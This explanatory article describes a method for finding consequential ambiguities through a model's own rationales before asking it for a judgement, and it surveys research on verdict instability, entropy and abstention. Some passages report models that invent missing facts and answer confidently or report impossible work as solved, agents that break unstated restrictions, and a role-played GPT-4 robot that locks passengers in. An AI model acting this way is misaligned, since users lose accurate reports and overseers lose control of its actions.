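# Using a Model's Own Rationales to Find and Resolve Ambiguities Before Asking for a Judgement

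## What the method does and when to use it

People now often ask large language models to judge whether an action was acceptable, whether a document complies with a policy, or how many points an answer deserves. The description of the case almost always leaves something out. The model fills the gap with an assumption, often without mentioning it, and the judgement may depend on that assumption. One remedy is to ask the model for its reasons, look in them for the assumptions that affect the judgement, settle those, and then ask again.

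Suppose a nurse shows a patient's record to one of the patient's relatives, and someone asks a model 20 times whether this was acceptable, using the same words in a fresh conversation each time. The model answers yes 11 times and no 9 times. The reasons given for all 11 yes answers assume that the patient had consented, and those for all 9 no answers assume that she had not. The description does not mention consent. Someone who saw only the tally might conclude that the model was guessing.

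The split matches a real distinction in the rules. Under guidance from the US health department, HHS, on the health privacy law HIPAA, a provider may discuss a patient's information with a relative if the patient is present, able to make health care decisions, and either agrees or does not object when given the chance. The provider may also rely on a professional judgement that she does not object. The guidance concerns conversation, and looking at the chart may go further, but it shows why consent would matter so much. The yes and no answers could both be right if the yes answers are about a nurse who had the patient's consent and the no answers are about one who did not.

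The verdict is the judgement the user wants, such as whether something is acceptable or compliant, or a score. Its rationale consists of the reasons the model gives for it, before or after stating it. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer, which is one source of rationales. An ambiguity is a feature of a case or rule that allows more than one reasonable reading. A common cause is underspecification, which means that a fact or requirement the verdict may depend on is missing.

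Most ambiguities don't affect the verdict. The nurse's case, for example, also leaves open which ward she worked on and what time it was. An ambiguity is consequential if different ways of resolving it lead to different verdicts. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) counts a question as ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. For judging cases, it helps to separate whether something is ambiguous from whether the ambiguity is consequential, since much of the task is sorting questions that could change the verdict, such as those about consent, from those that could not, such as which ward it was.

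### The loop

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Measure the instability. Ask for the verdict many times, both in the same words and in rewordings that keep the meaning. The repeats give the entropy, a measure of how spread out the verdicts are. It is zero when all agree, and a split of 11 to 9 comes to about 99% of the highest value that two answers allow. The rewordings give the prompt sensitivity, the degree to which verdicts change when the wording changes but the meaning does not.
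2. Elicit rationales for the verdicts on each side, and write down what each one takes for granted.
3. Check the rationales. A stated reason may be an afterthought. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced the verdict. One simple check is to write consent into the case, then write a refusal into it, and see whether the verdict follows.
4. Select the consequential ambiguities. Consent stays on the list and the ward comes off.
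5. Resolve them with a clarification, which is text added to a case or rule to settle an ambiguity. The missing fact has to come from someone who knows it, such as the patient or the ward. If nobody knows, the verdict has to stay conditional: acceptable if she had agreed, and otherwise not.
6. Re-query, that is, ask for the verdict again in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier answers cannot influence the new one.
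7. Test whether the verdicts improved. Agreement is not enough, because 20 identical wrong answers also have an entropy of zero. A placebo clarification helps here: added text of similar length and style that settles nothing relevant, such as a sentence about the layout of the ward. If the placebo steadies the verdicts as much as the real clarification did, then consent was not the explanation.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, or in related forms such as a chatbot that asks its user a question, so there is better evidence for the individual steps than for the full method.

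In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) say that a clarification must leave exactly one answer, and that this answer must be among those the original question allowed. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which could be Sterling Holloway (the 1967 film) or Scarlett Johansson (the 2016 film). Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film leaves one answer, but it isn't an answer to the original question. They also treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer, even if the wording differs. They tested their framework on factual questions and database queries, not on moral or legal verdicts, but the conditions carry over well enough. For example, "The patient had talked to the staff about her sister" leaves the ambiguity unresolved, and "The nurse showed the patient her own record" resolves it only by changing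 the case. A suitable clarification would be "The patient had asked the nurse to show her sister the record."

### Verdicts that further facts can overturn

A single missing fact can change an everyday judgement because such judgements are defeasible. *Defeasible Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so a further fact may defeat a conclusion that the premises support. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point about courts in 1949. A judge has to decide on an incomplete set of facts, those that the two parties present as relevant, and unusual circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the standard definition fits. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) calls new information a strengthener if it would make a person find a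 conclusion more likely to be true, and a weakener if it would make the conclusion seem less likely. In one of its examples, the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses grows stronger if they have asked you to chip in and weaker if you cannot afford it. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds a rationale for each such fact. For example, setting a fire in a field of dry grass is less acceptable because the fire is likely to burn out of control. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to ask for the facts that would change a moral verdict most.

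A verdict on a bare description is thus a default verdict, one that holds if nothing unusual is going on. In the nurse's case, different runs of the model make different assumptions about what is usual. We also can't always tell from the kind of fact whether it will count for or against an act. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that further considerations can even reverse a reason. For example, the pleasure an act gives is normally a reason for it, but becomes a reason against it if the people pleased are enjoying someone else's suffering. A fixed checklist of relevant facts would miss such reversals, which is a good argument for letting rationales suggest which gaps to fill.

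### Missing facts, unclear rules and conflicting values

Verdicts can be unstable for quite different reasons, and a clarification does not help with all of them.

The nurse's case is missing facts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) introduces its benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer with a similar case. An owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Sometimes the missing fact is about the person asking. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), researchers put the same questions to chatbots in English and in Chinese without naming a country, then coded by hand which jurisdiction each answer assumed. A user who reads one such answer may never notice that it describes another country's law.

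In other cases the facts are complete but the rule is unclear. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to "minimize harm". A model may read harm narrowly, as physical injury, or broadly, to include damage to feelings and reputation, and it may switch between the two. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the response provided it. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because leaving out established theories sacrificed factual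 accuracy. A sentence in the specification on whether deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy would have settled the disagreement, but more detail about the family would not have.

Conflicts between values are harder. Suppose that the patient had told the nurse to show the record to nobody, that it recorded a contagious infection, and that the relative lived with the patient. The facts are now known, but the rule that a nurse should keep confidences conflicts with the rule that one should protect people from serious harm. Two careful judges could agree on every fact and definition and still disagree on the verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians can represent such dilemmas as real conflicts rather than as the result of incompletely written rules.

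A clarification supplies a fact or a reading that the text lacked, and here the text lacks neither. One can add a priority rule, for instance that confidentiality may be broken only when a life is in danger. Legal systems do this. He and colleagues cite the clause of the US Constitution that puts federal law above conflicting state law. The verdicts may well agree once such a rule is added, but adding it means choosing between the values, and whoever does so should say so rather than present the rule as a clearer statement of the case.

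Unclear rules and conflicting values overlap in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe a clash in OpenAI's specification between the principle of assuming good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous content, which they attribute partly to the document not listing the risks at issue. Filling such gaps might resolve some of these clashes. A reasonable sign of a real conflict is that the rationales on both sides rely on the same facts and the same interpretation of the rule, and differ only in which considerations they give more weight.

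### Why a longer answer does not fill the gap

The extra rounds are still needed with modern models that reason before they answer, because reasoning within a single answer can't establish whether the patient consented. The model can only mention the gap or answer as though it weren't there. A single trace also shows only one assumption, so a reader can't tell from it that the next run would have assumed the opposite.

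Experiments support this, though they test the reasoning and not the loop. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts, compared with about 8% when the models were simply asked the same thing twice. Writing the reasons first therefore affects the verdict, but this doesn't show that it makes verdicts more stable. Models built to reason at length did little better, with verdicts flipping 19.4% of the time when they changed only the format of the request.

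A model that notices a gap may not act on it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on unanswerable questions, including school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. The reasoning traces identified the missing information within roughly their first quarter. Yet these models were worse at declining to answer than their non-reasoning counterparts, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in the trace. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under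 Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores noticing and declining separately. These are mostly small or older models, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. But in *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), five models sought clarification on only 33.7% of prompts from which the researchers had removed what the question was about.

A quicker alternative is to ask the model whether the question is ambiguous. Models can often tell, but Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that most of them also flag many clear questions. Learning that the question is ambiguous is of little use to someone judging the nurse, because nearly every short description is ambiguous in some respect. They need to know which missing detail would change the verdict, and they can find it by comparing the rationales for yes with the rationales for no.

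The loop can miss an ambiguity when every run makes the same assumption, even if that assumption is false. Tang and colleagues distinguish the readings that a question allows from the readings that a given model has learned and can answer. A model that has learned only about the 2016 *Jungle Book* will name Johansson every time. Likewise, if all 20 runs had assumed that the patient consented, the verdicts would have been unanimous and their rationales would have shown no disagreement to investigate.

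### Where it is useful

The simplest use is judging a single case that has consequences, such as a complaint against the nurse. The loop may take dozens of queries and a phone call to the ward, which is worthwhile when the verdict is unstable and someone can supply the missing fact. For a low-stakes question, a conditional answer takes less work.

The loop also suits grading in which a judge model (a language model used to grade or classify texts) applies a rubric (a written list of criteria) to thousands of items. One unclear phrase can then affect many verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification, one flagged 48.1% as problematic and the other two about 36%. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles rather than oversight. Clarifying a rule once fixes every case it affects, so the effort is justified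 sooner than it is for single cases.

The last main use is working out why a model did something alarming in a behavioural test. He and colleagues report a dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple who seemed unaware of it asked for the lobby, and the model shut the doors and locked them in. Its stated reason was to keep them safe, though the action alone looks hostile. Later in the story it let them go because, it said, holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. The laws do not specify whether confinement is itself a harm, or how to weigh it against infection. To learn what the model was disposed to do, a tester would have to settle both points in the instructions and run the scene again.

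## Measuring how unstable the verdicts are before clarification

To tell whether a clarification helped, we need to know how the verdicts looked without it. Twenty yes answers on the clarified version of the nurse's case mean little unless we know that the original description got 11. A baseline also gives a first clue about why the verdicts vary, because repeating a prompt, rewording it and sending it to another model each test a different source of variation.

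### Taking the baseline

The simplest test is to send the same prompt about 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Any variation in the verdicts then comes from randomness in the model's word choice, and it may mean that the model fills a gap in the prompt differently from run to run. It's best to use the same settings as in the real task, especially the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so a model that leans 55 to 45 towards yes may answer yes nearly every time, which hides the split.

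Next, we write five or more versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, and run each of them repeatedly too. Suppose five versions of the nurse's case get 11, 12, 10, 9 and 13 yes answers out of 20. The wording hardly matters here, and the verdict changes from one run to the next with every version. Now suppose they get 20, 19, 2, 1 and 13. The total is again 55 out of 100, but most of the variation is now between versions. Perhaps the versions with few yes answers say that the nurse "disclosed" the record, which hints that she shouldn't have. With only one run of each version, we could not tell these two situations apart.

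It is worth repeating these measurements with other models if possible, because a second model may bring up a reading that the first never does. Tang and colleagues found that larger models can generally answer more of the readings that a question allows, though even the strongest model they tested fell well short of the full number. Disagreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement within one, however, because models may also differ in knowledge or standards. The four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on everyday dilemmas agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average, even though the most consistent, GPT-4.1, gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of the dilemmas and the least consistent, DeepSeek V3, did so on 87%.

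### Flip rate and entropy

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from a reference verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the most common verdict from three runs on the original text as their reference. In the nurse's case, 11 of 20 runs on the original text returned yes, so the reference is yes. The other 9 runs differ from it, so the flip rate is 45% before any rewording. A rewording that gets 8 yes and 12 no has a flip rate of 60%, only 15 percentage points higher. Because the original split is so close, the choice of reference is also nearly arbitrary.

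Entropy needs no reference. If there are K possible verdicts, and p₁ is the share of runs that gave the first verdict, p₂ the share that gave the second and so on, then the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

A verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the entropy. For a split of 11 to 9, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, and the two terms are 0.47 and 0.52, which add up to about 0.99 bits. The maximum for two verdicts is 1 bit. A split of 19 to 1 gives 0.07 plus 0.22, or about 0.29 bits. Just one run with a different verdict therefore raises the entropy to more than a quarter of its maximum, so the tally is worth reporting as well.

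The maximum entropy grows with the number of possible verdicts. With five it is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1. The nurse's 11 to 9 split has a normalised entropy of 0.99 if the model could only answer yes or no, but 0.43 if it could choose from five verdicts and used two. Comparing entropies across tasks can therefore mislead if the tasks allow different numbers of verdicts.

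Small samples can also hide instability. A model that answers "no" 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of answering "yes" in all of 20 runs. Entropy estimated from a handful of runs also tends to be too low, because rare verdicts may not appear.

Even so, repeated runs are an easy way to find the cases that deserve more work. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 dilemmas 15 times each on every model. They computed the normalised entropy from 14 of the runs and kept the other as the reference for detecting flips, so that they didn't use the same run for both measures. Their statistical model predicted that altering the text would flip 15% to 25% of verdicts where the entropy was about 0.05, and 35% to 55% where it was 0.4. The correlation between entropy and flips was weak to moderate, from 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model, so some verdicts that look stable across repeated runs will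 still flip when someone rewords the dilemma.

### Separating wording from chance

A model can give different verdicts on identical prompts, so the effect of rewording is only the disagreement beyond that. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this effect for 25 judge models in *JudgeSense*. They gave the judges 880 items from collections that people had already labelled, each under two instructions that asked for the same decision, such as whether a statement was factually correct and whether it was accurate. They also sent the prompts again unchanged, and subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings.

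Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the response that people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. The researchers considered a loss of 2 points large enough to matter. When they stopped treating models from the same company as independent evidence, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold. Much of the coherence loss came from the number of scores available. It fell to 7.4 points when the researchers merged the scores into high and low. Someone who needs only a pass or fail can therefore get steadier verdicts by asking for just those two options.

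The subtraction can mislead if the judge is very noisy. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence score on 63.0% of repeated prompts and on 62.8% of reworded ones. That small difference is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because a judge this inconsistent on identical prompts has little agreement for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about a judge on any task where its repeat agreement is below 90%. The nurse's case is far below that, since two runs picked at random from the 20 agree less than half the time. For such a case it is better to compare whole tallies. A change from 11 yes answers to 1 would be hard to explain by chance, unlike a change from 11 to 13.

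The result also depends on the software around the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 20.6 points on coherence when the researchers called it directly, but 12.4 when they ran it through an agent harness, a program that gave it the items in batches of 50. The loss is subtracted from the model's repeat agreement, which was 99.8% when called directly but only 68.4% in the harness, so the smaller loss doesn't mean its verdicts were steadier. A baseline from one setup may therefore not hold in another.

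### Changes of wording, viewpoint and content

Prompt sensitivity covers only changes that keep the meaning, but many edits that look like rewording alter it. The table gives examples for the nurse's case.

| What changes | Example | What a different verdict may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same prompt in a fresh conversation | Chance, or an assumption that varies between runs |
| Wording | "Was this acceptable?" becomes "Was this all right?" | Prompt sensitivity |
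| Viewpoint | The nurse tells the story herself | The model draws conclusions from who is speaking |
| Content | A new sentence says that her colleagues approved | A reasonable response to new evidence, or undue deference to it |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested these kinds of change separately, on 2,939 dilemmas. Small edits, such as removing one sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the share that changed when the models were given identical prompts again. Retelling the story from another viewpoint flipped 24.3%. For nearly 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but flipped after a retelling. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered texts and found that all kept the central conflict.

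These flips may not be errors. The retellings dropped the forum's way of asking for judgement, and those in the third person turned the narrator into "the main person". Someone who asks whether they behaved badly has at least considered the possibility, and a human judge might take that into account too. But if the question is whether the act itself was acceptable, the verdict should not depend on whether the narrator considered this. For a baseline, it is best to keep the viewpoint fixed and test changes of viewpoint separately.

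Some edits add content to the dilemma. In one case, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new sentence gives some information about his attitude but none about what he did. Overall, such additions, including remarks that other people had taken one side, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Counting these flips as prompt sensitivity would mix poor judgement with proper responses to new information.

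The format of the request mattered as much as the viewpoint. Moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5% of verdicts. Giving the models the dilemma with no instructions changed 55%, but that figure is less certain because another model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, and many replies blamed nobody in particular or gave only advice. The format should stay the same between the baseline and the re-query, because a change of format could otherwise look like the effect of a clarification.

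### How much comes from underspecification

If missing information makes verdicts unstable, prompts that leave more out should give less stable results. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on written output, which is closely related to verdicts. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For example, travel advice should warn about the weather. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. The researchers then used scripts and judge models to measure how often the outputs met each requirement, whether or not the prompt stated it.

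In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, where the share of such cases was 22.9%. The nurse's case is closer to these conditional requirements, because whether consent matters depends on what else happened. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when it was left out.

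Success on unstated requirements was also less stable, varying more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on stated ones. When the researchers moved a prompt to a newer version of the same model, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for it. After an update, a model may no longer make an assumption it used to make reliably, so a baseline needs repeating whenever the model changes.

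Stating more requirements in a prompt can make a model follow each one less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but when it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but many of the losses were not due to conflicts. Automatically searching for which requirements to state raised performance by 3.8% and made the prompts over 40% shorter. Newer models may handle long lists better, but these results support adding only the facts that could change a verdict, rather than every detail someone could ask about.

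Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, studied something closer to verdicts, because their models had to choose a label. They compared minimal prompts, which gave no instruction and at most implied the possible labels, with prompts that stated both the task and the labels. They tested five models, each with and without training to follow instructions, on seven datasets, including sentiment, news topics and multiple-choice questions. They used ten prompts of each kind and set the temperature to zero so that differences came from the prompts.

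On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but only by 2% to 3% across the fuller ones. Average accuracy rose by only about 3% with the fuller prompts, and on the news dataset they did worse than minimal ones for every model. Part of the problem with minimal prompts was that the models gave the labels very low probabilities, often below one in 100,000. The researchers took the most probable label as the answer, so tiny fluctuations decided it.

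Two remedies worked on both kinds of prompt. Adding two solved examples per label gave the most consistent improvement. Calibration, which measures how far a model favours each label when the input is empty and then corrects for it, helped slightly less and was less reliable. Combining the two added little. Calibration can make answers steadier even though it adds no information about the task, so answers that are steadier than the baseline don't prove that a clarification resolved an ambiguity. A re-query therefore needs a control, such as the placebo clarification.

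These results support the claim that underspecification causes part of prompt sensitivity, at least for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. However, the minimal prompts lacked a description of the task rather than a fact about the case. A clear task also does not remove the effect, since the prompts in *JudgeSense* specified exactly which answers were allowed, and the judges still changed some verdicts after a rewording.

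More direct evidence comes from *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), in which a second model read several answers to the same question and diagnosed why they differed. Clarifying the question greatly reduced the variation where the diagnosis was ambiguity, but had little effect where it was missing knowledge. For questions to clinical databases, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly scores ambiguity in the question separately from instability in the model, a distinction that entropy alone can't make. It recommends clarification for ambiguity and human review for instability. A quarter of the questions scored high on both, and these accounted for 51% of the errors.

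### Stable verdicts that rest on an assumption

A high flip rate shows that something is wrong, but a low one doesn't show that the prompt is clear, since the model may make the same unsupported assumption in every run. In *JudgeSense*, a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets a perfect score.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows how common this can be. The researchers took 539 factual questions and removed an essential detail from each, as in asking when "that building" went up without saying which one. People checked that no reading was clearly more likely than the others. Five models asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of these questions. They mostly settled on one reading and gave consistent answers, so measures of uncertainty were lower than for ordinary questions that the models got wrong. The prompt allowed only a short answer, which probably discouraged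 clarifying questions, but people who use judge models usually demand a bare label too, so the result is relevant here. Su and Cardie also found that models typically answered more than 95% of questions, including ambiguous ones.

The same experiment also produced the opposite error. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert and has four equally good answers available, it may give each one equally often. The entropy is then 2 bits, although the question is clear and every reply is correct. A judge model's scores could split in the same harmless way on an essay for which either a 3 or a 4 would be correct.

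Using several models helps less than one might hope. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that all the models tested chose the same wrong answer to some questions about cause and effect, even when the questions were paraphrased. The researchers took this as a sign that the questions were ambiguous, and many of them contained hedged phrases such as "may influence". But a shared mistake would produce the same pattern. Models that learned from similar texts can share assumptions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

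A better check is to vary the missing fact. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) introduced a method that generates several clarifications of a question and measures how much the answers differ between them. Suppose all 20 runs on the nurse's case had returned yes, giving an entropy of zero. We write one version in which the patient agreed and another in which she refused, and run each 20 times. If the first gets 20 yes answers and the second gets 20 no answers, the entropy within each version is still zero, but the entropy of all 40 verdicts together is 1 bit. The verdict depended on consent, which repeating the original case could not show. This figure gives both versions equal weight, so it shows that the missing fact matters but not how likely either version is. The check also works only for missing facts that someone has already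 thought of.

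## Getting rationales that show what the model assumed

It is easy to test whether consent matters once someone has thought of it, but harder to find the gaps that nobody has thought of. Rationales can help because they may state facts that the model assumed in reaching its verdict. But models seldom mention these facts unprompted, and how we ask for them affects what we learn and sometimes the verdict too.

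### Models often recognise a gap and answer anyway

Su and Cardie tested how often models recognise ambiguity and how often they act on it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions in which people had marked the ambiguous ones. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. The test also included 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each with only one possible reading. Ten models answered the questions. In a separate test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, explained why and listed the possible interpretations.

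In the judging test, eight of the ten models recognised about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 55% and GPT-4 only 15%. Yet when asked to answer the questions, seven of the models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous ones, and the lowest rate was 86%. No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones (4.9%).

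Asking a model outright whether something is ambiguous has the opposite problem. Apart from GPT-4, the models called between 30% and 68% of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o recognised the largest share of the ambiguous questions, 80%, but it also flagged 62% of the clear ones and 65% of the rewrites. So if a model still calls a case ambiguous after a clarification, that is only weak evidence that the clarification failed. Compared with people, the models too often attributed ambiguity to a name that several things share, and too rarely to scope, such as whether a question about where the First World War was fought concerns continents or single battles. In the nurse's case, a question of scope would be how much of the record she showed.

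Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but it didn't help the models notice ambiguity. Six of the ten models recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions, and the models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. A long policy document attached to a case might have the same effect, even if it doesn't cover the missing fact.

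The newest of these models, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, so the exact rates may be out of date. But later models show a similar gap when they work as agents on multi-step tasks. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three systems that search for sources and write reports. When all the important details were missing, GPT-5.4 with search tools showed no sign of recognising the problem in 55% to 74% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and asked the user for more information in 13% to 18%. When only the scope was missing, such as the country or the group of patients, it asked in fewer than 2%. One question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsillectomy was removed, a smaller system called DR Tulu shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and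 its score on the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks. They made the goal, the context or a restriction vague, or left it out. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, so the software around the model matters too. When the researchers left out a restriction, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the restriction, which the agents could hardly have known about without asking. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) takes its title from its main finding, and its tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

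*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Du and Hu examined the internal activity of models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters as they read mathematics and coding questions, some of which had no valid answer. Before the model began its reply, a single pattern of activity separated the impossible questions from the others. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening the first pattern changed how often the models responded to the impossibility, so they could use the information, but it did not normally lead them to refuse. Questions with a missing fact are different from impossible ones, but if something similar happens with them, asking a model directly for its assumptions could bring out some that an ordinary answer leaves unmentioned.

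### What a reasoning trace adds

A model's reasoning trace may already contain the assumption it made. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, on 1,311 standard mathematics problems rewritten to remove either a necessary premise or the goal. For example, one version says that a bicycle is travelling and asks for its speed, and another gives the speed but contains no question. The models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time when given only the problem, and about 50% of the time when also told to ask if necessary.

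The researchers could read the traces of only two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, because the other companies did not provide them. They looked at the cases in which these two models had failed to ask. Where a premise was missing, the models tried to deal with the gap in about three quarters of the traces, for instance by assuming a value, and recognised that they needed to ask in 19% to 28%. In one trace, the model decided that it was best to request more details and drafted the question, but then gave a final answer. Where the goal was missing, the models made one up in more than 90% of the traces and recognised a need to ask in at most 5%. These figures are approximate, because a model classified the traces and looked at only the first ten steps of the longer ones.

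A trace therefore has two advantages over an explanation requested afterwards. It comes from the same run as the verdict, and it may contain an assumption that the final answer omits. But traces are long and hard to compare. When a premise was missing and the models did not ask for it, their traces were usually longer than for complete problems, sometimes more than twice as long. Many providers also withhold the trace or supply only a summary. If the full trace is available, it is worth both searching it for assumptions and requesting a short explanation in a standard format. Neither the trace nor the explanation is certain to show what produced the verdict, so finding that out needs a separate test.

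### Missing facts in moral cases

Unlike a mathematics problem, a moral case has no definite list of premises. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) tested whether models can identify which further facts would matter to a moral judgement. Six models and a group of people without philosophical training read short moral scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any additional information that could affect it. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which came from a model.

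The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Raters judged four of the six models better than the human group at identifying missing information. The advantage was small, since the best model, DeepSeek V3, would win about 55% of comparisons with the human answers. However, the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario, so the models were compared with a higher standard than a typical respondent's answer.

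Published scenarios make the task easier because they leave out most irrelevant details, so for the second experiment the researchers used 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details mixed in and less morally loaded language. This time, only Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the human group at identifying missing information. Three models, including Gemini, did worse than the human group at picking out the morally relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an expected win rate of about 41%. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay group on any of the five questions. The raters judged how good an answer seemed, agreeing with the majority about 73% of the time, so these results do not establish that the missing facts would have changed anyone's verdict. The prompt also explicitly asked for missing information, so the experiments did not test whether the models would raise it without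 being asked.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that pessimistic results partly reflect how researchers question the models. Lazar also worked on the earlier study, but the new paper mainly reanalyses MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet. On 100 of these dilemmas, open-ended answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68% to 72% against the philosophers' criteria. When the models wrote lists of criteria, as the philosophers had, their lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The difference was larger for four small models, which rose from 54–58% to 81–86%.

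Some of this gain may come from the task being easier. A list can include a point without applying it, and a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that fairly general criteria can match many of them. Of the criteria about distinguishing facts from assumptions, 371 appeared only in the models' lists and 55 only in the philosophers'. But recommending this distinction is easier than making it in a particular case. The reanalysis also does little to answer the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, because the MoReBench dilemmas are carefully curated too. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on them and still fail in messier situations where it has to work out for itself what matters.

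### Free text or fixed fields

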